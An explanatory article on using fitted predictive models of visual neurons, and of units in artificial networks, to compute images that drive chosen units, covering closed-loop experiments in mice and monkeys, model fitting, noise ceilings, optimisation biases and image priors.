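# Using predictive models of neurons to generate inputs that drive chosen units, in brains and in artificial networks

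## What is a predictive model of a neuron, and why build inputs from it?

A predictive model of a neuron is a program that takes a stimulus, usually an image, and estimates how strongly the neuron will respond. Neuroscientists build one by showing an animal many images, recording the neuron's activity, and adjusting an artificial neural network until its output matches the recordings. Researchers usually call this an encoding model, and they call a large one that covers many neurons a digital twin. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), for example, uses digital twins of 438 monkey neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and 205 in V4, a later area in the same pathway.

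An experimenter can use such a model to search for the image with the highest predicted response, show that image to the animal, and check whether the neuron responds as predicted. Two groups published experiments of this kind in 2019, one on mice and one on macaque monkeys. Researchers use nearly the same method to compute inputs for units in artificial neural networks, including vision models and, more recently, language models.

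A *unit* here means whatever the experimenter wants to drive. In a brain it may be a single neuron, or a recording site where one electrode picks up several neurons. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, worked with monkey V4 sites and did not assume that each electrode recorded only one cell. In an artificial network a unit is an artificial neuron or a feature, a direction in the space of the network's internal values that researchers take to represent one property of the input. The *response* of a biological unit is a number that summarises its activity shortly after the stimulus appears, such as a count of its electrical impulses. The corresponding number in an artificial network is the unit's *activation*. A neuron's *receptive field* is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its response. *A computational theory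 of visual receptive fields* recounts that Hartline took the term from the study of reflexes, where it had meant a patch of skin. Some papers also use it for the pattern of light and dark that a neuron prefers within that area. A test *in vivo* is done on the living brain, and a test *in silico* is done on the model.

### The search problem

Suppose an experimenter is recording from one neuron and wants to know which stimulus it responds to most. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write the problem as

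$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

where $x$ is the stimulus as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of every pixel), $f(x)$ is the neuron's expected response, and $X$ is the set of stimuli that the experimenter allows. Nobody knows $f$. The experimenter can only sample it, one presentation at a time, and the response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next.

Showing a neuron every possible image is impractical, even if the images are small and grey. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed mice 5,000 different photographs in a session, plus another 100 repeated ten times each. Each picture appeared for half a second, followed by a blank of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the 6,000 presentations took about an hour and a half. For modelling, the group shrank the pictures to 64 × 36 pixels,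 or 2,304 brightness values per image. If every pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have 694 digits. Even a patch of five by five black-or-white pixels has 33.5 million versions, and showing them all at the same pace, day and night, would take most of a year.

The count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because images that differ in one pixel usually produce almost the same response. But DiMattina and Zhang point out that the number of stimuli in even a coarse grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

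One alternative to arbitrary images is a large random sample of photographs. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested this on units of artificial vision networks, where they could check over 1.4 million photographs. The best response in a random sample grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the sample's size. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, the best of the whole collection gave 40.55, and an image composed by a search algorithm gave 72.42. So a sample of realistic size misses the best photograph, and even the best photograph can fall well short of the unit's strongest possible response.

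### Earlier ways of finding a preferred stimulus

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from the cat's visual cortex in 1958, searched by hand for stimuli that would drive its cells. They projected small spots onto the retina of an anaesthetised cat and listened to the cell's impulses over a loudspeaker. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that after about a month the cells still would not respond to spots. Then they held one cell for nine hours. It did not respond for the first three or four, but later fired rapidly as they were inserting a glass slide with a black dot on it. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded to that line only within a narrow range of orientations. Such recordings led to the division into simple cells, which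 need the line at one particular place, and complex cells, which respond to it anywhere in the receptive field.

Later experimenters often worked from fixed sets of stimuli, such as gratings, curves or faces. Xiao and Kreiman say these sets are chosen through a mixture of natural image statistics, theory, behavioural relevance, intuition and lucky finds. Testing a neuron on a fixed set can show which of those stimuli it responds to most, but stimuli outside the set may drive it more strongly.

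A more systematic approach estimates a linear filter. The experimenter shows white noise, images whose pixels vary at random, and averages the ones that preceded strong responses, a procedure known as reverse correlation. Suppose the neuron multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a rising curve $g$:

$$f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$$

The average then recovers the weights $w$, up to scale. It also gives the neuron's best stimulus, because among all images of equal contrast, a scaled copy of $w$ has the largest $w \cdot x$.

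Many cortical neurons do not work like this. Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, identify the hidden assumption of linearity as the limit of reverse correlation, and complex cells show why it matters. A standard description of them, the energy model, squares the outputs of two striped filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle against the other, and adds them:

$$f(x) = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

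Because of the squaring, an image and its photographic negative produce the same response. Averaging the images that excited the cell therefore cancels the bright bars against the dark ones and leaves something close to uniform grey. *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* (2019) describes a V1 neuron whose linear estimate was a blur without clear light and dark regions. An image computed from a fitted network showed those regions clearly, and further analysis identified the neuron as a complex cell.

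*Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg, 2017) reports a starker contrast in monkey V1. A linear model's predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.008, and a deep network's at 0.56. The gap probably overstates the network's advantage, because a linear model of the 33 × 33 pixel images has 1,089 weights and the study had only 270 images. Some of the linear model's failure may therefore come from a shortage of data rather than from the neurons. Walker and colleagues made a fairer comparison by removing the nonlinear steps from their own network, and found that the full version still predicted better.

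In another approach, an algorithm searches for effective stimuli by testing them on the living neuron and changing the stimulus after each batch of responses. DiMattina and Zhang trace this approach to a hill-climbing method called ALOPEX, which early experimenters tried on frogs. Walker and colleagues considered such methods impractical for their purpose because an experiment yields too few responses from any one cell to search more than a few dimensions.

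### The closed loop

With a fitted model, most of the search for inputs can be done on a computer instead of in the animal. A *closed loop* experiment records responses, fits a model to them, uses the model to compute new inputs, and presents those inputs to the same units. Walker and colleagues used a deep network as the model and called their version an *inception loop*. One neuron in the V1 of one of their mice can serve as an example.

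On the first day, the mouse sits above a treadmill facing a screen while a microscope measures fluorescence that rises when the neuron is active. The screen shows the 5,000 photographs, and each yields one number, the neuron's activity over the roughly half-second that the picture is visible. This *recording* step makes three assumptions. The first is that one number per image is enough (the group deliberately ignored how the response unfolds in time). The second is that the neuron responds consistently enough for a model to learn from it, which the repeated images test. The third is that ordinary photographs contain the patterns this neuron responds to.

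The group then fits the model overnight, training a network to predict the recorded response to each photograph. The trained network, $\hat f$, approximates the unknown function $f$. Its accuracy on new photographs is easy to measure, but the next step relies on its predictions for images that may look nothing like photographs, where its accuracy is an assumption. Walker and colleagues note that deep networks do not necessarily generalise beyond the kind of data they were trained on. Working in monkeys, Bashivan and colleagues instead took a network that others had trained to classify photographs and learned only a linear map from one of its layers to the V4 sites. This works only if that layer carries the same visual information as V4, which is a further assumption. Neither kind of model describes the brain's wiring. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) stresses that digital twins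 are not circuit-level models of cortex, and finds that a twin's predictive accuracy does not fully characterise how it represents images.

Then the *optimising*. The computer starts from random noise and improves it in small steps with the help of the *gradient*, a list of 2,304 numbers, one for each pixel, which give the change in the predicted response per small increase in that pixel's brightness. Each step moves the image a little way along the gradient:

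$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla \hat f(x)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is the main practical reason for having a model. A living neuron supplies no gradient, and to estimate one by nudging each pixel in turn would take 2,304 presentations, about 35 minutes at the pace above, for a single step and with noise in every measurement. The network delivers the whole list in one calculation. The end point is the neuron's *most exciting input*, or MEI: the image with the highest predicted response within stated limits. The limits matter because many neurons fire more whenever contrast goes up, so that a search without them would partly rediscover contrast. The step also assumes that the climb does not end on a minor summit. Walker and colleagues checked this by starting from different noise images, and arrived at much the same picture each time.

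Over the following days, the mouse sees the computed image and comparison images. This step, *showing again*, tests the assumptions of the earlier steps together. It also assumes that the microscope is still recording the same neuron and that the neuron's preferences have not drifted. Walker and colleagues matched cells across days with a three-dimensional map of the tissue. Bashivan and colleagues required a site's responses to 25 reference images to correlate at 0.8 or higher between days. The computed images passed the test in most of the mouse neurons tested. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) reports pushing monkey V4 sites beyond their naturally occurring activity.

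The optimising step came from research on artificial networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what the units of these networks had learned, and *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits them with introducing the problem under the name activation maximisation. Kindel and colleagues applied "DeepDream-like" techniques from the same line of work to their model of monkey V1, and proposed showing the results to animals but had not yet done so. Walker and colleagues cite Erhan's report for their own procedure. Applying the method to artificial networks is therefore partly a return to its original use. Much of the apparatus is unnecessary there, because a researcher with access to the network can read any activation exactly and compute its true gradient, with nothing to record and no $\hat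 f$ to fit. Neuroscientists had to add the practice of testing a computed input on a system other than the one that produced it.

### Driving, explaining and steering

We can ask three questions about a computed input, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The first is whether the input drives the unit, that is, produces the high response that the model predicts. The second is whether it reveals what the unit represents. The third is whether driving the unit changes behaviour, meaning what an animal perceives or does, or what an artificial network outputs.

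An input can drive a unit strongly without showing much about what the unit responds to. DiMattina and Zhang describe a neuron that is sensitive to one property of the stimulus and indifferent to another. Its best stimuli form a ridge along which all are equally effective, and finding one of them, even correctly, doesn't reveal the others. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found a related problem in monkeys. They used the firing of one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of the visual pathway, to guide two image generators at once. One generator tended to produce textures and the other photographic objects. The first produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird-like creature on grass, and the site fired about equally for both. Someone who saw only the second image might have concluded that the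 site responds specifically to birds. Wang and Ponce think it more likely responds to a local detail common to both images, a curved edge like the one along the bird's neck.

Knowing what a unit responds to does not tell us what effect it has. The difference is easiest to see in language models, where researchers can inspect both. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) studies the features found by sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into many rarely active directions. It sorts these features by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output, and uses the difference to explain weak results in earlier attempts at steering. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) likewise measures separately which words a feature responds to and which words it makes more likely, and notes that a feature may do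 neither and instead affect which earlier words the network attends to.

An image that drives the chosen neuron in a brain also changes the activity of many other neurons, so if the animal behaves differently, that neuron may not be the cause. One way to address this is to stimulate the tissue directly. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes using a model to choose the images and the sites in visual cortex to stimulate with current, then testing the model's predictions in vivo.

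## How is such a model fitted, and how accurate is it?

An encoding model first turns the image into a set of features, such as edges or textures at each position, and then combines those features into a predicted response for one neuron. Learning good features takes far more data than a single neuron can supply, so modellers either train the feature-computing part on thousands of neurons at once or take it from a network that others have trained for a different purpose. Deng, Schwendeman and Guan (2024), in *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning*, call the first kind of model data-driven and the second task-driven.

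### Features learned from the recordings

Walker and colleagues trained their model's features directly on the mouse recordings. All neurons share one part of the model, the *core*, which is a convolutional network. It slides small filters over the image and computes how well each filter matches the local patch at every position. The resulting grid of numbers for each filter is called a feature map. The core has three layers with 32 filters each. The first layer's filters cover 15 × 15 pixels of the image, and the later layers apply 7 × 7 filters to the previous layer's feature maps. A nonlinear step follows each layer.

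Each neuron also has a small *readout* of its own, which turns the features into a predicted response $\hat r_i$ for neuron $i$:

$$\hat r_i = g\big(w_i \cdot v(x_i, y_i) + b_i\big)$$

Here $v(x, y)$ is the list of feature values at position $(x, y)$, and $(x_i, y_i)$ is the one position the readout for neuron $i$ uses. The list $w_i$ has a weight for each feature, $b_i$ is a constant, and $g$ is an increasing function that keeps the prediction positive. Fitting the model to a neuron therefore means finding where its receptive field lies and which features matter there.

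This arrangement needs far fewer parameters. With 32 feature maps at the input's resolution of 64 × 36, a separate weight for every feature at every position would mean 73,728 weights per neuron, and the group had fewer than 5,000 images to learn them from. A position, 32 feature weights and the constant come to 35 numbers. But the modeller has to assume that the neuron responds to some combination of features around a single place.

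The mouse's behaviour complicates matters, because nobody can practically train a mouse to hold its gaze still, and the same picture lands on a different part of the retina when the eye moves. A small additional network, the *shifter*, converts the measured position of the pupil into a displacement $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$ that applies to all neurons alike. Neurons in visual cortex also respond more or less strongly depending on how alert the animal is. A second small network, the *modulator*, takes the width of the pupil, the rate at which it is changing and the running speed, and computes a gain $m_i$ for each neuron. With both corrections the readout becomes

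$$\hat r_i = m_i \; g\big(w_i \cdot v(x_i + \Delta x,\; y_i + \Delta y) + b_i\big)$$

The group kept the 100 repeated images for the final test and divided the other 5,000 at random into 4,477 for training and 523 for deciding when to stop. Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the *Poisson loss*, which for one image and $M$ neurons with recorded responses $r_i$ is

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\hat r_i - r_i \log \hat r_i\big)$$

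For a single neuron, the slope of this expression with respect to the prediction is $1 - r_i/\hat r_i$, which is zero when the prediction equals the recorded response. The slope is −1 if the model predicts 1 and the recorded response is 2, but only −0.1 if the model predicts 10 and the response is 11. An error of the same size therefore affects the fit less when the response is large. This suits neurons whose strong responses vary more from one presentation to the next, as in a Poisson process, where the variance equals the mean.

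Every neuron's error helps adjust the same core, so each image provides thousands of numbers to learn from. The model could still memorise noise in its training images, so Walker and colleagues added penalties that favour smooth filters in the first layer and few active maps in the later ones. They also stopped training after ten passes through the data without improvement on the 523 validation images.

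### Features borrowed from an object-recognition network

The photograph classifier that Bashivan and colleagues borrowed was a convolutional network called AlexNet, and they left its weights as they were. They predicted the response of each V4 site $n$ from the feature maps of its third convolutional layer, Conv-3:

$$\hat r_n = \sum_{x,y} s_n(x,y) \sum_k w_n(k)\, a_k(x,y) + b_n$$

The activation of feature $k$ at position $(x,y)$ is $a_k(x,y)$, and $w_n(k)$ is that feature's weight for site $n$. The *spatial mask* $s_n$ assigns a weight to each position, so it can cover an extended region, whereas the mouse readout takes its values from one point. Both formulas simplify the readout by specifying location separately from feature weights, which assumes that the preferred combination of features is the same across the receptive field.

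A borrowed core needs much less recording time, because only the mapping has to be fitted. But more data from a site can't make up for features that Conv-3 lacks. Researchers who model human brain scans often accept the same tradeoff.

For mice, the evidence now favours learning the features from recordings. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which pretrained weights helped little, and note that the best mouse models before theirs were data-driven. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, attribute the shift towards data-driven models to the growth of large neural datasets. Pretrained features could easily work better when only a few hundred images are available, as in some of the monkey experiments.

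### Noise ceilings and what the scores mean

A neuron responds differently each time it is shown the same image, so even a perfect model cannot predict single responses exactly. Suppose a neuron's single responses to a set of images have a variance of 10. Differences between the images account for 4 of this, which is called the *explainable variance*, and the other 6 appears even when the image stays the same. A model that captures 3 of those 4 units explains 75% of the explainable variance and 30% of the total variance. A perfect model would explain 40% of the total variance, and this limit is called the *noise ceiling*.

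Experimenters estimate the explainable part by repeating images. Averaging over $N$ presentations leaves the image-driven variance $S$ intact and divides the noise variance by $N$. If $V_1$ is the variance across images of single responses and $V_N$ the variance of the averaged ones, then

$$S = \frac{N V_N - V_1}{N-1}$$

With ten presentations, the neuron in the example has $V_N = 4 + 6/10 = 4.6$, and the formula gives back $(46 - 10)/9 = 4$. Wang and colleagues use this estimate in their *normalised correlation*. They correlate the model's predictions with the averaged responses and divide by $\sqrt{S/V_N}$, the correlation that a perfect model would reach.

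Walker and colleagues estimated a ceiling in another way. For each neuron, they averaged all but one of the ten responses to every test image and correlated that average with the response they had left out. They called the result the *oracle* and measured how close the model's correlation with single responses came to it. Deng and colleagues reported both a plain correlation with the averaged responses and the fraction of explainable variance. The choice of score matters a good deal. The table shows this by scoring one model of the imaginary neuron in each way, assuming ten presentations per image and correctly scaled predictions.

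| Measure | Score of the example model | Where the measure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total variance in single responses | 30% | – |
| Correlation with single responses | 0.55 | Walker and colleagues |
| Share of explainable variance | 75% | Bashivan and colleagues; Deng and colleagues |
| Correlation with the average of ten responses | 0.81 | Deng and colleagues |
| Normalised correlation | 0.87 | Wang and colleagues |
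| Fraction of the oracle | 94% | Walker and colleagues |

The last figure is the highest partly because the oracle is below the true ceiling. An average of nine responses still contains noise, so it predicts the tenth slightly worse than a perfect model would.

On natural images held out from training, Walker and colleagues' network reached 77.8% of the oracle in mouse V1, and Bashivan and colleagues' network accounted for 89% of the explainable variance in macaque V4. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a ratio of correlations and the second a ratio of variances. Squaring 0.778 gives a rough conversion to explainable variance of about 61%, which is probably an overestimate because the oracle lies below the highest achievable correlation. Even the converted figures do not show which design is better, because the two experiments also differed in species, recording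 method and definition of a unit.

Some of the variation that a ceiling counts as noise may be predictable. If a neuron responds more strongly whenever the mouse runs, a model that receives the running speed as an input can predict the neuron's response better than the average of earlier responses to the same picture does. A model with behavioural inputs could therefore, in principle, score above 100%. Walker and colleagues recognised this, and they held those inputs at their average values when they computed the 77.8%.

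Deng and colleagues' scores come from SENSORIUM 2022, a public competition whose organisers never released the neurons' responses to the final test images. This protects the scores from tuning to the test set. The model ranked first in the track that allowed no behavioural inputs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.600 with the averaged responses and captured 55.8% of the explainable variance in a mouse's V1, improvements of about 14% and 28% over the baseline model. Much of the gain came from averaging several networks trained on different divisions of the data. Averaging five networks improved the correlation by about 5% over a single network, and going from five to ten added less than 1%.

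Scores for individual neurons also vary widely around these averages. In the five mice whose responses the group could inspect, the correlation exceeded 0.65 for nearly half of the neurons and fell below 0.35 for about 7%. An experimenter who wants to drive a particular neuron therefore needs to know that neuron's score. Walker and colleagues computed images for only 150 neurons in each mouse, all of which responded reliably and were predicted comparatively well by their models.

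### A core that carries over to new animals

Until recently, most groups fitted a new model to each experiment, so each model was limited by what it could learn from an hour or so of recording. Wang and colleagues recorded responses to natural videos from about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, and trained one core on pooled data from eight of the mice. These data covered around 66,000 neurons in six visual areas and more than 900 minutes of video. They call the result a *foundation core*, after foundation models, the large AI models that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

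The model follows the same plan as the one from 2019, with larger parts. Its core handles time as well as space, using filters that extend over several video frames and a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier moments. A module that traces rays of light from the monitor to the retina takes over the role of the shifter, and a small recurrent network tracks running and pupil size. The readout again consists of a position and a list of feature weights, now 512 of them:

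$$\hat r_i(t) = \exp\big(w_i \cdot h_t(x_i, y_i) + b_i\big)$$

where $h_t(x_i, y_i)$ holds the core's features at time $t$ and at the neuron's position. Removing the eye-tracking module lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the behavioural one lowered it by 2.8%. Replacing the Poisson loss with the squared error cost 9.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over earlier models to the amount of data.

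To model a new mouse, the group froze the core and fitted only the other parts. For comparison, they also trained complete models on the new mouse alone. These needed more than 60 minutes of video for the median normalised correlation to pass 0.65 in every mouse, while the models with the frozen core needed less than 30 minutes. The core had evidently learned something about mouse visual cortex that holds across animals.

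The group also tested these models on types of stimuli absent from the training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. The frozen core improved predictions for all of them. With 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, models using the frozen core reached a median normalised correlation above 0.55 for the striped patches. The individual models needed more than an hour to reach that level. By the conversion used above, 0.55 corresponds to roughly 30% of the explainable variance, so the predictions were useful but left most of that variance unexplained.

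The models did better at recovering a neuron's basic preferences. Wang and colleagues measured each neuron's preferred orientation in the mouse and then in the model. The two estimates differed by a median of 4 degrees among the 11% of neurons with the sharpest tuning, and by a median of 7 degrees in a broader group of 43%. These figures come from the April 2025 article, to which Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026) have since published an *Author Correction*.

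The model covers the mouse of the MICrONS project, in which neuroscientists recorded the responses of more than 70,000 neurons and then sliced the same tissue for electron microscopy to reconstruct its wiring. The average recording lasted only 42 minutes, and the frozen core raised the median normalised correlation from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), other researchers use this digital twin to work out functional properties of the MICrONS neurons, relying on its accuracy with unfamiliar stimuli. Researchers can no longer show that mouse new images, so confidence in such results has to come from tests on other animals.

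Similar twins now exist for other parts of the visual system. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) describes one for the retina's nerve endings in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. Its readout also combines a position with feature weights, and the positions it learned from the responses correspond to where the nerve endings lie in the tissue. *Letting the neural code speak* used twins of monkey neurons to screen 1.2 million photographs for each neuron.

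### Accuracy at the inputs an optimiser picks

All the scores so far are averages over stimuli that people chose without using the model. An optimiser chooses its input using only the model's predictions, and for several reasons the model may be much less accurate on that input than the average suggests.

A test set of photographs contains very few strong stimuli. Walker and colleagues took 5,000 new photographs, cut each to the region of a neuron's most exciting input (MEI), matched the contrast, and used the model to predict the neuron's response. On average, 1.6% of the photographs had predicted responses more than half as strong as the MEI's, and 0.04% had responses more than three quarters as strong. At those rates, a test set of 100 such photographs would include one or two above half, and only about one set in 25 would include any above three quarters. The model's score on such a test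 set therefore depends almost entirely on how well it predicts weak and moderate responses.

Natural images also leave parts of the model undetermined. Imagine a neuron whose response is the sum of two neighbouring pixels, measured as brightness above or below grey:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2$$

Suppose that the two pixels are equally bright in every training photograph. The model

$$\hat f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$$

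then predicts every response perfectly, because both expressions come to twice the common brightness. Now let an optimiser search for the best image of fixed contrast, with $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 2$. It will choose $x_1 \approx 1.34$ and $x_2 \approx -0.45$, for which the model predicts a response of 4.47. The neuron would actually give 0.89, less than half of the 2 that it gives when both pixels equal 1. The model had a perfect score on photographs and still led the optimiser to a poor stimulus.

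Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar but not identical, so the data weakly constrain how the model's output depends on the difference between them. Penalties during training can also help. A penalty on large weights would have selected the correct model in this example, because $x_1 + x_2$ has the smallest weights of all the formulas that fit. But such a penalty relies on an assumption about how a neuron responds to images missing from the training set, and for some neurons that assumption may be wrong.

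Even if a model's errors are random and average out over many images, choosing the image with the highest prediction favours overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 candidate images would each drive a neuron to a response of 10, and that the model's predictions scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 13, but that image will still produce a response of 10. An optimiser that follows the gradient is more exposed to this problem than one that picks from a list, because it can keep changing the image in whatever direction raises the prediction.

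Correlation does not depend on scale, so a model that predicts exactly half of every response still has a perfect correlation. It would rank images correctly but underestimate how far above its usual range a neuron could go.

Researchers can check for some of these failures before returning to the animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), which depends heavily on digital twins, reports that their accuracy was similar for high and low responses, but this check excluded sparsely firing neurons. A neuron that stays silent for most images provides few strong responses to check, yet a computer search would be most useful for this kind of neuron. The same study tested its chosen stimuli on a second model. This exposes errors peculiar to one network, but two networks fitted to the same photographs can both be inaccurate on images unlike those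 photographs. Wang and colleagues went further by comparing their model with real neurons on dots and noise patterns outside its training range, but they had not selected those patterns because the model predicted strong responses to them. Bashivan and colleagues tested their V4 model against real neurons on images they had used the model to compute, and found it less accurate on them than on photographs.

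## How is an input computed from the model?

To compute a most exciting input (MEI), the optimiser compares images of equal contrast. Let $x$ be the list of pixel values measured from mid-grey, so that a uniform grey screen is all zeros. The length of this list, $\|x\|$, then measures contrast, and the MEI of the fitted model $\hat f$ is

$$\hat x = \arg\max_{\|x\|=c}\ \hat f(x)$$

Even a linear unit, the simplest kind, has no best image without the limit $c$, because its response doubles when the contrast doubles. With the limit, its best image is a copy of its weights scaled to $c$, so no search is needed.

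### How the search exploits errors in the model

Suppose a linear unit has weights $w = (3, 4, 0)$, and the experimenter allows only inputs of length 1. The input that drives the unit most is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which gives a response of 5. Now suppose the model's fitted weights are $\hat w = (3, 4, 2)$, so only the third is wrong. The model predicts the largest response, 5.39, for an input of about $(0.56, 0.74, 0.37)$. The unit's actual response to that input is only 4.64, because the third component takes up some of the allowed length but has no effect on the unit.

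The same model predicts the response to $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ exactly. The error matters because the optimiser moves towards inputs whose responses the model overestimates. If the third fitted weight were −2 instead of 2, the optimiser would make the third input negative. The model would again predict 5.39, and the unit would again give 4.64.

Picking the highest of many predictions favours overestimates, and the same holds for a search over all allowed inputs. Let $x^*$ be the unit's true best input. By definition,

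$$\hat f(\hat x) \ge \hat f(x^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x^*) \ge f(\hat x)$$

If the model's prediction for $x^*$ is right on average, then its prediction for $\hat x$ is on average at least as high as the unit's true maximum. The unit's actual response to $\hat x$ cannot exceed that maximum, so the model tends to overestimate this response. If the model underestimates all strong responses, the bias can disappear or reverse.

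With thousands of pixels, small errors in the fitted weights add up. Suppose a unit's 2,304 weights form a vector of length 5, and each fitted weight is off by 0.1, up or down at random. The errors then form a vector of length $0.1 \times \sqrt{2304} = 4.8$, almost as long as the weight vector. The model would predict a response of about 6.9 to its best image, but the unit's actual response would be about 3.6.

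### Gradient ascent from noise

No formula gives the image that most excites a chosen unit in a deep network, so Walker and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of the unit's predicted response. On its own, this procedure tends to fill the image with fine-grained noise, because training on photographs does little to constrain the model at that scale. They found that this noise obscures the useful part of the gradient and depends heavily on the starting image, so they took several measures to reduce it.

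They trained four copies of the network from different random starting weights and averaged the four gradients at every step. Averaging reduces errors that only one copy makes. In the example with 2,304 weights, averaging four models with independent errors would halve the error per pixel to 0.05. The predicted response would fall to about 5.5, and the actual response would rise to about 4.5. But averaging cannot remove an error that all four copies share because they learned from the same photographs.

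After each step, they also blurred the image slightly, reducing the width of the blur as the optimisation went on. The wider early blur removes grain left over from the starting noise, so the coarse layout of the image settles first. Shrinking the blur lets fine detail that the neuron really prefers appear later, whereas a blur of constant width would erase it.

The gradient itself went through a low-pass filter before the group added it to the image. They split the gradient into striped patterns of different fineness and multiplied each one by

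$$G(\omega_x, \omega_y) \propto (\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

where $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the numbers of cycles per unit of distance across and down the image. The filter is gentle. The finest vertical stripes that fit into a 64-pixel width have 32 cycles, and the filter gives them half the weight of stripes with a single cycle. Fine patterns can still form, but only if the model favours them consistently over many steps.

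After the optimisation, Walker and colleagues set all images to the same mean brightness and the same contrast. This prevents an image from winning the later comparison in the animal merely because it is stronger. For a linear unit it makes no difference whether one fixes the contrast during the search or afterwards, but for other units it can. Take a unit with the response

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2^2$$

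Among inputs of length 10, the best is about $(1.5, 9.9)$, because the squared term dominates at high contrast. Scaled down to length 1, this input gives a response of 1.4, while $(1, 0)$ gives 3. An optimiser can avoid the problem by rescaling the image after every step:

$$x \leftarrow c\,\frac{x + \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x)}{\|x + \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x)\|}$$

These measures also affect the resulting image. When the group ran the same procedure on a linear version of their network, whose best image is known in advance, they obtained what they describe as a highly regularised version of the linear receptive field. They chose $\alpha$ by looking at the resulting images. The smoothness of a published MEI therefore comes partly from the settings, and is weak evidence that the neuron prefers smooth patterns.

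An MEI computed this way covers the whole frame, but the neuron responds to only part of it. To find that part, Walker and colleagues outlined the pixels that differed most from the average brightness, faded everything outside the outline to grey, and shrank the outline step by step until the predicted response fell below 90% of its original value. They used the final outline as a mask to crop the comparison photographs.

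### One unit, or one against the rest

The objective so far has been the predicted response of one unit, $\hat r_t$. An image that maximises it may excite many other units as well. An experimenter who wants to drive the target and leave its neighbours quiet needs a different objective, and Bashivan and colleagues used the *softmax score* for this purpose in their monkey experiments:

$$S_t = \frac{e^{\hat r_t}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

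The sum runs over all recorded units, including the target. If the target's predicted response is 3 and four other units are at 0, the score is $e^3/(e^3 + 4) \approx 0.83$. Suppose a change to the image raises the target to 4 but also raises the others to 2. This change improves the single-unit objective but lowers the softmax score to 0.65.

Near the starting point of that example, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.17 for an increase of 1 in the target's response, and by about 0.04 for a decrease of 1 in any one of the others. The optimiser therefore mostly raises the target's response while it is behind, and later mostly lowers the response of whichever neighbour is closest to it. The score depends only on differences between responses, so an image can score well by suppressing the neighbours without driving the target very hard. Those differences depend on the scale of each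 unit's responses, so the experimenter has to put the responses on a common scale first.

The same approach applies to other objectives. *NeuroVolve* (2025), which computes images from models of human brain scans, lets the user set target response levels for several brain regions at once and searches for an image whose predicted responses match them.

### Image priors

Penalties against noise amount to an assumption about which images are plausible, and such an assumption is called an *image prior*. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes its regulariser in these terms, as a restriction of the search to a suitable subset of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the connection exact. If $s(x)$ is the unit's activation, $R(x)$ a penalty on implausible images and $\lambda$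 its strength, then maximising

$$s(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. The second factor acts as a prior that the researcher wrote by hand. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, for example, makes smooth images more probable than sharp ones, and the results come out too smooth.

A stricter prior can repair the toy model with weights $(3, 4, 2)$. Suppose that the third input is zero in every natural image, and that the experimenter allows only natural images. The optimiser then returns $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the unit's response is 5, as the model predicts. But if the unit's true weights were $(3, 4, 2)$, the same restriction would hide its real preference for the third input. The search would still return an image with a response of 5, although an unnatural image could produce 5.39, and the experimenter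 might conclude that the third input has no effect.

#### Generator networks

One way to impose such a restriction is to search through the inputs of a *generator*, a network that others have trained to turn a short list of numbers, the code $z$, into a realistic image $G(z)$. Many generators come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from photographs. The optimiser now looks for

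$$z^* = \arg\max_z\ \hat f\big(G(z)\big)$$

and leaves the generator and the encoding model unchanged. It can pass the gradient back through both networks to learn how each number in the code affects the prediction.
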